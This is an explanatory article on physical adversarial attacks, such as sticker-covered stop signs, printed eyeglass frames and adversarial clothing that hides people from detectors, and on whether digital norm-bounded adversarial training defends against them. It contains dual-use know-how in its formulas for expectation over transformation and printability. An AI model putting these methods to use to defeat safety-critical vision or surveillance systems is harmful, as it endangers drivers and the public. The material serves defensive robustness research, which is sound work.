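# Physical-world adversarial attacks and whether digital adversarial training protects against them

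## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A physical-world adversarial attack is a change to a real scene, such as a printed sticker on a road sign, that makes an image-recognition system err when a camera films it. In adversarial training, the best-known defence against manipulated images, developers attack their own model while it is learning and train it on the resulting images. Most of that training has used faint digital changes spread over every pixel of an image file, which a sticker can't reproduce. Whether it also protects against physical attacks depends on exactly what the training does.

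### What the models output

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as one number (for grey) or three (for colour) between 0 and 255. An image classifier takes in these numbers and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list, such as 0.90 for "cat" and 0.06 for "dog", and its answer is the label with the highest probability. This research often uses two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 contains tiny 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and ImageNet contains full-size photographs in a thousand classes.

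An object detector has a harder task because it must classify and locate all the objects in an image at once (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *PBCAT*). It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A detector that looks for people in a street scene may return five boxes or none, and an attacker who wants to hide needs it to return no box for him.

Both kinds of model are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, the developer computes a loss for each training image, a number that is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The developer then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how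 steeply the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. The developer adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of images.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still label it correctly. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a simple one-step attack reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

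Computers can't easily check whether a person would still recognise an altered image, so researchers limit the size of the alteration instead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input that is a small distance from the original. A norm measures this distance by combining all the pixel changes into a single number.

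Suppose an attacker changes the values of three grey pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 108, 142 and 203. The changes are +8, −8 and +3. The ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity") is the size of the largest single change, here 8. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of 64 + 64 + 9, or about 11.7. If the attacker instead raises only the first pixel, by 11, both norms are 11, so this second change is larger than the first by the ℓ∞ norm but smaller by the ℓ2 norm. A limit on the norm, written ε (epsilon), determines which changes the attacker may make. Of these two changes, a limit of ε = 8 in ℓ∞ allows only the first, and a limit of ε = 11.5 in ℓ2 allows only the second.

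Papers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255, about 3% of the range. The standard ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change, but only slightly. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. For example, an ℓ2 change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

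A change that stays under such a limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation. The limit is one part of a threat model, which specifies how an attacker may change an input and what the attacker knows about the model.

### Projected gradient descent

Within the limit there are more possible changes than anyone could try. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for one that makes the model fail. Like training, PGD uses the gradient of the loss, but it keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

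1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
3. Shift every pixel by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Pull back any pixel that now lies further than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

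In symbols, for an ℓ∞ limit, with x the original image, xₜ the image after t rounds and y the right label:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Suppose ε is 8, α is 2, and the random start has moved the pixels of the three-pixel image from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 143 and 207. If the gradient there is 0.40, −0.10 and 0.02, one round first moves the pixels to 105, 141 and 209, because the step uses only the gradient's signs. The second pixel can't go below 142 or the third above 208, so the projection moves them back to those limits, and the round ends at 105, 142 and 208. The method comes to use the whole ℓ∞ allowance on nearly every pixel because even a pixel with a tiny gradient, like the third, takes a full step.

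The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step of size ε. PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient after each small step. No one can prove how close PGD comes to the worst possible change for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

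### Scoring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, commonly measured only on images the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 45 of those 90 after an attack, its robust accuracy is 45% and the attack success rate measured this way is 50%.

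Detectors need a different score because they can miss objects, report ones that aren't there or put the box in the wrong place. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more of the true objects but also returns more false ones, and average precision (AP) summarises this tradeoff in one number. AP50 counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two identical boxes 100 pixels wide overlap by 0.54 if one is shifted sideways by 30 pixels, which counts as correct, but by 0.43 if it is shifted by 40, which doesn't. AP50 runs from 0 to 100, and a robust detector's score stays high under attack.

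### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one formula, and most later work starts from it:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is a search for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss, and PGD approximates this search. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images, in which the developer computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them to lower the loss. The developer then repeats the search against the new parameters, because the old adversarial examples are of little use once the model has adjusted to them.

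Danskin's theorem says that following the gradient at the worst image lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still observed the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. Trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2 per image, their CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

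The inner search takes a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameter update needs one more of each. Training with T steps therefore takes at least T + 1 times as much computation as standard training, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). For the usual ten steps, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly lower factor of nine. The paper's best CIFAR-10 model needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and hundreds of millions of synthetic images to reach a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

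*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training to nearly that of ordinary training by taking the gradients for the pixels and the parameters from the same backward pass. Li and colleagues later used this method for detectors. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) added a random start to the one-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues had found useless for training at large perturbation limits. This made the attack effective for training, and they reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for "free" training. One-step training can still collapse, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting, and its results on harder images are still weak. *SORA* (2026), a recent refinement, reports 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% robust accuracy on a hundred-class version of ImageNet at a limit of 8/255.

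Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this gap for 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, with perturbations limited in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Compared with ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the easiest of four benchmarks to 17.5 on the hardest. The most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard had 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reached 91% clean accuracy.

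Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the trade-off exists in a simple artificial task, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019) restate in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. In this task, one feature of the input agrees with the label most of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that combines the weak features can be very accurate, but a tiny change to all of them at once reverses its prediction. A classifier that must withstand such changes has to rely on the single strong feature, which is sometimes wrong. Real photographs are more complicated, so the proof makes the trade-off plausible for them but does not establish it.

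One should not expect robust accuracy to reach 100%, because even a perturbation with a small norm can make an image unrecognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images on which their best model failed. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they concluded that 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly enough to count. They estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set. The study is small and used in-house judges, but it suggests that the norm is only a rough stand-in for human judgement.

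### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can compute its gradients directly. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on another available model and hopes it also works on the target. Transfer of robustness, by contrast, means protection against one kind of attack gained by training on another. The results of Mądry and colleagues for their CIFAR-10 model show how much the score depends on the attacker.

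| Attack, ℓ∞ limit 8 | Accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Someone who ran only the first of these attacks would have thought the model almost immune. An attack can fail just because the attacker searched poorly, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

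The remedy is an adaptive attack, one optimised against the defended model with full knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker must design it after the defence is complete, restricted only by the threat model. Adaptive attacks are most clearly needed against defences that make the gradient unhelpful to an attacker. For example, k-Winners-Take-All replaces a standard part of the network with one that passes on only the k largest signals in each layer. Small changes to the input then make the output jump, so the gradient no longer points in a useful direction. Standard PGD fails, but adversarial examples may still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can switch to a search that needs only the model's output scores. If the defence instead cleans the image with a filter first, the attacker can often compute the gradient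 as though the filter left the image unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including k-Winners-Take-All. Almost all of these defences had been tested adaptively by their inventors, who often reused attacks designed for other defences. A test described as adaptive is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the attack fits that defence. Adversarial training has a better record, and Li and colleagues say it is widely recognised as effective against adaptive attacks.

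Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues use that label's frequency to compute an ℓ2 distance within which, with high statistical confidence, no change to the image can alter the answer, whatever attack method is used.

### The question

Adversarial training can only guarantee protection against changes in the set S in the formula. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed. Mądry and colleagues filled S with small ℓ∞ changes, and most later work has done the same. Li and colleagues point out that such changes are impractical in the physical world, and Tramèr and Boneh note that defences fitted to one type of change typically come with no guarantee against others. Is a model trained only against faint changes to every pixel any harder to fool with a sticker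 or a printed shirt, or must its developers first train it on something similar? And why have so few researchers tested this?

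## What makes an attack physical

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes a physical attacker as someone who manipulates the physical state that a model analyses but has no control over how the camera digitises it. Papers on defences often use "physical" more loosely, to include attacks that no camera recorded.

### Edited files and real objects

A norm-bounded perturbation exists only in an image file, so to use one directly, an attacker has to alter the image after the camera captures it and before the model receives it. A simulated physical attack also exists only in a file, but the altered pixels depict a sticker, glasses or a patterned shirt, and the software can change those pixels by large amounts. In a real-object attack, someone prints, wears, paints or projects the pattern, and a camera photographs the result.

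Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, define physical attacks as changes to the object being photographed. However, they work only with stickers and eyeglass frames digitally pasted into images, and they leave aside viewing angle and printability. They also use "physical" and "physically realizable" interchangeably, whereas Sharif and colleagues had used "physically realizable" for glasses that they printed and wore. A model described as resisting "physically realizable attacks" may therefore have been tested against printed objects or only against digitally edited images.

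Wu and colleagues take this shortcut because a digitally pasted sticker loses nothing to the printer or the camera. They therefore regard their simulated attacker as somewhat stronger than a real one, so a defence that withstands it should also withstand a real attack. This follows only if the simulation includes every way a real sticker can look in a photograph. A sticker pasted flat onto an image never curls, shines or catches a shadow, and only experiments with both kinds of attack can show how much these differences matter.

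### From the file to the model's input

A real-object attack usually starts as a pattern in a file on the attacker's computer. The pattern then passes through several stages before it reaches the model, and each stage alters it.

The first obstacle is the printer, which can't produce every colour that a file can specify and reproduces the rest inexactly. Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned some perturbations and found an average error of 22.9 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. When they let a digital attack alter a whole face, an average change of 1.7 per pixel fooled the network every time. Printing would add an error about thirteen times as large as that perturbation, so they concluded that such an attack was unlikely to work on a real face.

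The attacker must then attach the print to something. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that an attacker can alter a road sign but not the scenery behind it, which changes as the camera moves. A digital attack that changes the whole picture therefore loses every change outside the sign. Placement is also imprecise because glasses slip and cloth folds.

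A camera in a car approaching a sign films it from a constantly changing distance and angle. From far away the sign covers few pixels, so fine detail disappears, and from the side the pattern looks squashed. When a person wearing a printed patch turns round, the camera may record only part of the patch. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls this the segment-missing problem.

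Light and the camera's processing also change the colours. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested such distortions one at a time, in software, on 1,000 images perturbed within an ℓ∞ limit of 16. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted attacks and fewer than 20% of the targeted ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks that used many small steps. Finally, software crops the photograph and resizes it to the dimensions the model accepts, which shifts and blends the pixels again.

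### Optimising a pattern for many views

A pattern computed for one exact image often stops working after a slight rotation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. In the form that they used, the attacker looks for the pattern x′ that gives

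max over x′ of E₍ₜ ᵢₙ T₎ [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here x is the object's original surface pattern and x′ is the altered one. Each t is a simulated view of the object, with its own angle, distance, light and noise, and T is the range of these views. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y* in that view. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, in a colour space that roughly matches human perception, and λ is the weight of the penalty for this difference. E is the average over views.

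Suppose one pattern gives the chosen label a probability of 0.99 from the front, 0.10 from the left and 0.05 from the right, while another gives 0.60 from all three. The average log-probability is −1.77 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second. If both look equally close to the original, EOT scores the second higher, although the first is much better from the front.

No one can compute the average over every possible view, so the attacker estimates it. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of random views, renders the pattern in each, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues simulated any rotation, light from half to double the normal strength, errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, and camera noise.

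They found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the pattern, which is one reason real-object attacks tend to be far more visible than norm-bounded perturbations. EOT also provides no guarantee for views outside the simulated range. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that purely synthetic views miss subtle physical effects, so they added real photographs of the sign taken from different distances and angles and in different light.

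Simulated views don't by themselves keep the pattern within the colours that a printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues handled this with a non-printability score, which the optimisation tries to keep low. For a colour p̂ and a set P of colours that the printer can reproduce, it is

NPS(p̂) = ∏ over p in P of |p̂ − p|

This score multiplies the distances from p̂ to every printable colour. If p̂ is printable, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. For a printer with only two greys, 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, a requested grey of 0.2 scores 0, a grey of 0.25 scores 0.05 × 0.45 ≈ 0.02, and pure white scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Sharif and colleagues found their set P by printing a palette and photographing it, then reduced the result to 30 representative colours to save computation.

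They also added a smoothness term, the total variation of the pattern r:

TV(r) = Σ over i, j of √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Total variation compares each pixel's value with those of two neighbours, one in the next row and one in the next column. If values range from 0 to 1, a pixel in a flat area adds nothing to the total, while one in a black-and-white checkerboard adds √2. Cameras can't reliably record extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so an attack that depends on them may vanish in the photograph. Smooth patches of colour also look more natural. Adding total variation to the attack's loss makes the attack somewhat weaker on screen but helps the pattern survive printing.

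### The founding attacks

Kurakin and colleagues showed in July 2016 that faint perturbations can survive being printed and photographed with a phone. They attacked ImageNet photographs digitally, without adapting the attack to the camera, and printed them on an office printer beside the clean versions. They then photographed the pages by hand, roughly head-on, in ordinary indoor light. Codes in the corners let software straighten and crop each picture. With the one-step attack FGSM and an ℓ∞ limit of 16, the classifier labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images correctly, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones.

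The next table gives the share of successful digital attacks that stopped working after the images were printed and photographed. Each test used only about a hundred images, so small differences are unreliable.

| ℓ∞ limit | FGSM, one step | Many steps, untargeted | Many steps, targeted at the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
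| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The attacks that were strongest digitally lost the most strength when the images were printed and photographed. At a perturbation limit of 16, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the digital images but only to 60.0% on the photographs, not far below the 71.1% for clean prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps find subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily.

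In October 2016, Sharif and colleagues took the opposite approach by confining the attack to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, and letting those pixels change by large amounts. They printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair and fixed them to real glasses. Three of the researchers tested them on two networks the team had trained, one to recognise ten people and the other 143. The wearers avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. One wearer reached 80% only with larger frames, perhaps because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photographs. Everyone stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression, in a room without exterior windows, so the experiment doesn't show how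 well the glasses would work in a street.

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues tested an attack outdoors by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A mask kept the changes inside shapes that resembled graffiti or abstract art. In stationary tests at various distances and angles, the abstract design succeeded in every image and the graffiti design in two-thirds of them. They then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the abstract design succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. They counted only views in which the classifier correctly identified a sign without stickers. But the target was their own small network, which classified only 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped the sign out of each photograph by hand. With partly random crops, the abstract design's success rate fell from 100% to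 an average of 70%.

A solid object, unlike a flat print, can be seen from any side. Athalye and colleagues therefore included the rendering of a 3D model in the transformation t and optimised the model's surface colours. They had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in these colours and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle, the attackers' randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in ten. The physical test covered only two objects, but in simulation the attack had an average success rate of 83.4% across 200 textures on ten 3D models.

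All of these attacks fitted the pattern to a particular face, sign or object. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, December 2017) introduced a universal patch, a sticker meant to work in any scene. Brown and colleagues applied EOT to random photographs and positions as well as random views of the patch. When they photographed a banana on a table, the classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the printed sticker beside it, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think the patch works because an ImageNet classifier must choose one label for a picture that may show several things, and it learns to choose the most prominent. The physical evidence is mainly demonstrations, and they didn't optimise the patch for printing. On an independent phone app, the patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the image.

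Researchers disagree about whether a physical attack must be inconspicuous. Sharif and colleagues required it, and so do Wu and colleagues, who accept a few stickers on a stop sign but not a poster covering the whole sign. Brown and colleagues, who made the toaster sticker, argue that many models run without anyone checking each image, so an attacker may not care whether people notice. If they are right, defences must handle much larger changes than they would against an attacker trying to avoid notice.

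In 2022, Hu and colleagues made a cloth version of the patch to hide people from detectors. Repeating a patch across fabric doesn't work well because the camera records pieces of several copies. In a digital test, a patch from 2019 reduced a detector's average precision from 100 to 35, but randomly cut pieces of the repeated patch reduced it only to 83. Hu and colleagues instead optimised a texture so that any piece of it would work, and random pieces reduced average precision to 36.

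They printed this texture on polyester and had a tailor make a dress, a T-shirt and a skirt. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera two metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The attack success rate, averaged over nine detector confidence thresholds, was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, compared with 9% for cloth with random colours. Larger garments worked better because they showed the camera more of the texture. The attack almost always worked from the front and back but was weaker from the side and at longer distances.

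### What attacks of 2025 and 2026 have added

Recent work on clothing has tried to make the patterns look ordinary and to improve the simulations used to design them. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) compose a military-style camouflage from small tiles and optimise both the tiles and their arrangement. They dress a detailed 3D model of a person in the pattern, rather than pasting flat patches onto photographs, and render it from different distances and angles, in sun, rain, dusk and night. When they had the clothing made and filmed people wearing it, its success rate was above 90% at most viewing angles, whereas ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In simulation, the success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres.

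Attackers have also widened the range of conditions and targets. Wang and colleagues cite, among others, a 2025 attack designed for motion blur and a 2026 attack that uses clothing to evade detectors that combine visible-light and thermal images. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tests one set of clothes against several defences, in simulation and in front of a camera.

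### Hard cases

The word "physical" describes where the attacker intervenes. How well adversarial training protects against an attack depends on whether the resulting pixel changes belong to the set S that the developer trained against. Some physical attacks produce pixel changes that are close to norm-bounded.

A printed norm-bounded example is a real-object attack because a camera records the print. The resulting photo differs from the original file by far more than the norm limit, but so does a photo of a clean print, so it is fairer to compare photos of the two prints taken under the same conditions. The difference between these photos may still be faint and spread over the whole picture, so norm-bounded training has a better chance against this attack than against a bold sticker.

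*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) shows that such faint attacks can be strong. Its attacks used ℓ∞ limits from 2 to 16 and accounted for the effects of printing and photographing, and in many cases they reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. The experiment used six printed pictures, with markers on the page that let software straighten and crop the photographs. The attacker also controlled the entire picture, including the background, which isn't possible with a street sign. Li and colleagues' remark that norm-bounded changes are impractical in the physical world is therefore too broad, because they can work on printed pictures, but it remains reasonable for objects in a scene. Eykholt and colleagues' poster attack lies between these cases. They printed a subtle perturbation over the whole face of a stop sign but left the background unchanged, and it fooled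 their classifier in every stationary and drive-by test.

Suppose someone puts a translucent sticker on a camera's lens that faintly tints the whole image. The sticker is a physical object, but it changes every pixel only slightly. If it lowers every blue value by 1.5%, no value changes by more than 4 out of 255, so the tint is within the standard ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet. A model that resists all changes within that limit would resist this one too. But in a 224-by-224 image of medium brightness, the same tint has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, which exceeds an ℓ2 limit of 1.0. A darker tint would exceed both limits. The attacker also has much less freedom than one using PGD, because a sticker so close to the lens is out of focus and can add only a general tint or a few blurred spots.

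Deliberately casting a shadow or projecting a pattern onto an object is a real-object attack because it changes the scene before the camera records it, even though it leaves nothing on the object. A tree's shadow that happens to confuse a model is an ordinary error. A shadow can only darken a surface, while a projector can only brighten it and has little effect in strong sunlight. Even so, a shadow that halves the brightness of a white sign changes its pixel values by over 100, far beyond any usual ℓ∞ limit. Training on simulated stickers includes such a shadow in principle if it fits inside the region where a sticker may go, but a shadow across half the sign lies outside both the norm-bounded set and the set of small stickers.

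## What it means for robustness to transfer

Researchers use "transfer" in four senses. Two describe an attack carrying over to new conditions, and two describe a defence doing so.

### Four senses of the word

An attack transfers between models when an adversarial example built on one model also fools another. It transfers to the physical world when a digital pattern still fools the model after someone prints and photographs it, as in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

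Robustness transfers between attacks when training on one kind of attack protects against another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used 32 attacks of five types to test when and how much this happens. Robustness transfers from simulation to real objects when a model that withstands stickers pasted into images by software also withstands printed ones.

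For digital adversarial training to protect against physical attacks, robustness would have to transfer from norm-bounded perturbations to simulated stickers, and then from simulated stickers to real ones. An experimenter can also test a norm-trained model directly with printed objects, but if the model fails, the experimenter won't know which step went wrong.

The different senses of "transfer" are easy to confuse in practice. Suppose a team holds a printed patch in front of an adversarially trained model and the model still gives the right answer. The training may have helped, but printing may also have spoiled the pattern, or the team may have computed the patch on another model and it didn't work on this one. In the last two cases the attack failed to transfer, and the model's robustness remains unknown.

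### Source and target threat models

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, provide definitions that make the question precise. They describe a threat model as a neighbourhood N(x), the set of all images into which the attacker may turn the image x. The set always includes x itself, because the attacker may leave the image alone. What the attacker knows about the model is a separate matter. A model f then has the expected adversarial loss

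L_N(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ( f(x′), y ) ]

This is the average loss on new images when the attacker picks the worst member of each neighbourhood. The developer trains against a source threat model S, and the attacker uses a target threat model T. In the adversarial training formula, S was the set of allowed changes, but here S(x) is the set of images those changes produce.

An adversary is foreseen if T lies inside S, as when a developer trains with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and the attacker stays within 4/255. The worst image in the smaller set can't be worse than the worst image in the larger one, so L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f), and a low loss on the source guarantees a low loss on the target. An adversary is unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. Then L_T(f) is at least as large as L_S(f), and the definition doesn't limit how much larger it can be. One of Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10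 networks, trained with a limit of 8/255, kept 47.5% accuracy at that limit and 28.1% at 12/255.

During training the developer can't observe either of these expected losses. The developer sees only L̂_S(f), the average adversarial loss on the training images. The generalisation gap is the distance from that number to the loss that matters:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [ L_T(f) − L_S(f) ] + [ L_S(f) − L̂_S(f) ]

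The left bracket is the threat-model gap, which comes from a new attack, and the right bracket is the sample gap, which comes from testing on new images. If the adversarial loss is 0.8 on the training images, 1.1 on new images under the same attack and 2.6 on new images under the target attack, the total gap of 1.8 consists of a threat-model gap of 1.5 and a sample gap of 0.3. More training images could shrink the sample gap but might not reduce the threat-model gap. Earlier theory dealt with the sample gap, and Dai and colleagues add a bound on the threat-model gap, based on how much the model's internal features vary across the target set.

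Wu and colleagues call a simulated sticker attack somewhat stronger than a real one. In these terms, they treat real stickers as a foreseen adversary for a model trained on simulated ones.

### A faint change everywhere and a strong change in one place

Neither of these relations holds between norm-bounded perturbations and stickers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. With values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to about 0.031. The ℓ2 length of the change is greatest when every value changes by that much, which gives 0.031 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2.

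A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. The attacker can set each value anywhere between 0 and 1, and so can change each by at least 0.5. Changing all of them by 0.5 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 43.3.

| | ℓ∞ change, limit 8/255, fully used | 50×50 patch, every value moved by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 150,528 | 7,500 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.031 | 0.5 |
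| Straight-line length (ℓ2) | 12.2 | 43.3 |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 4,722 | 3,750 |

The patch changes values by about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Compared with the faint change, it is more than three times as large in ℓ2 but smaller in ℓ1, the norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes. The faint change reaches 143,028 values that the patch can't touch, while the patch can change its own values by much more than the ℓ∞ limit allows. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a patch is not just a larger norm-bounded perturbation.

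A patch that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 is also a norm-bounded perturbation, so a model robust to all such perturbations withstands it. But this patch has an ℓ2 norm of at most 2.7 and is too faint to be worth printing. Outside this overlap, robustness to one kind of attack does not guarantee robustness to the other, whether the attack is a stronger patch or a faint change to the whole image.

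To include the patch in the norm-bounded set, the developer would have to raise the ℓ∞ limit to at least 0.5. Every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker could then turn any photograph into a blank grey rectangle, which no model can label correctly. An ℓ2 limit of 43.3 is less absurd but still far beyond what training has achieved. In a follow-up study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Their best network trained on ℓ2 attacks was 19.9% accurate against ℓ2 attacks of length 18.8, less than half the length of the patch.

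Training may still give some protection without a guarantee, because it changes how the model responds to all images, including ones outside the set. That change could also do harm. Tramèr and Boneh show how much, using the artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1, and there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the right label with random noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features then averages 200 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sum is right about 98% of the time.

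An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by that amount and move their sum by 400, from 200 to −200, which reverses the answer of a classifier that uses the sum. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its answer, because a shift of 0.04 can't turn +1 into −1. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can flip the strong feature by using the whole limit on it, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2, which is too little to change the first classifier's answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task does better than guessing when its error is averaged over the two attacks.

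The ℓ1 attack resembles a sticker because it makes a large change in a small area. On real image datasets, though, the conflict was usually milder. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a model against several attacks at once, its error rate was typically 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of models trained on each attack separately.

### Taking the union of the two sets

A patch attacker is neither foreseen nor unforeseen in Dai and colleagues' sense, because the set of patched images neither lies inside the norm-bounded set S nor contains it. Their framework applies if the target is the union T = S ∪ P, where P(x) contains the patched versions of x. For each image, this attacker can use a norm-bounded perturbation or a patch, whichever works better. T then contains S, and the threat-model gap measures how much worse the model performs when the attacker can also use patches.

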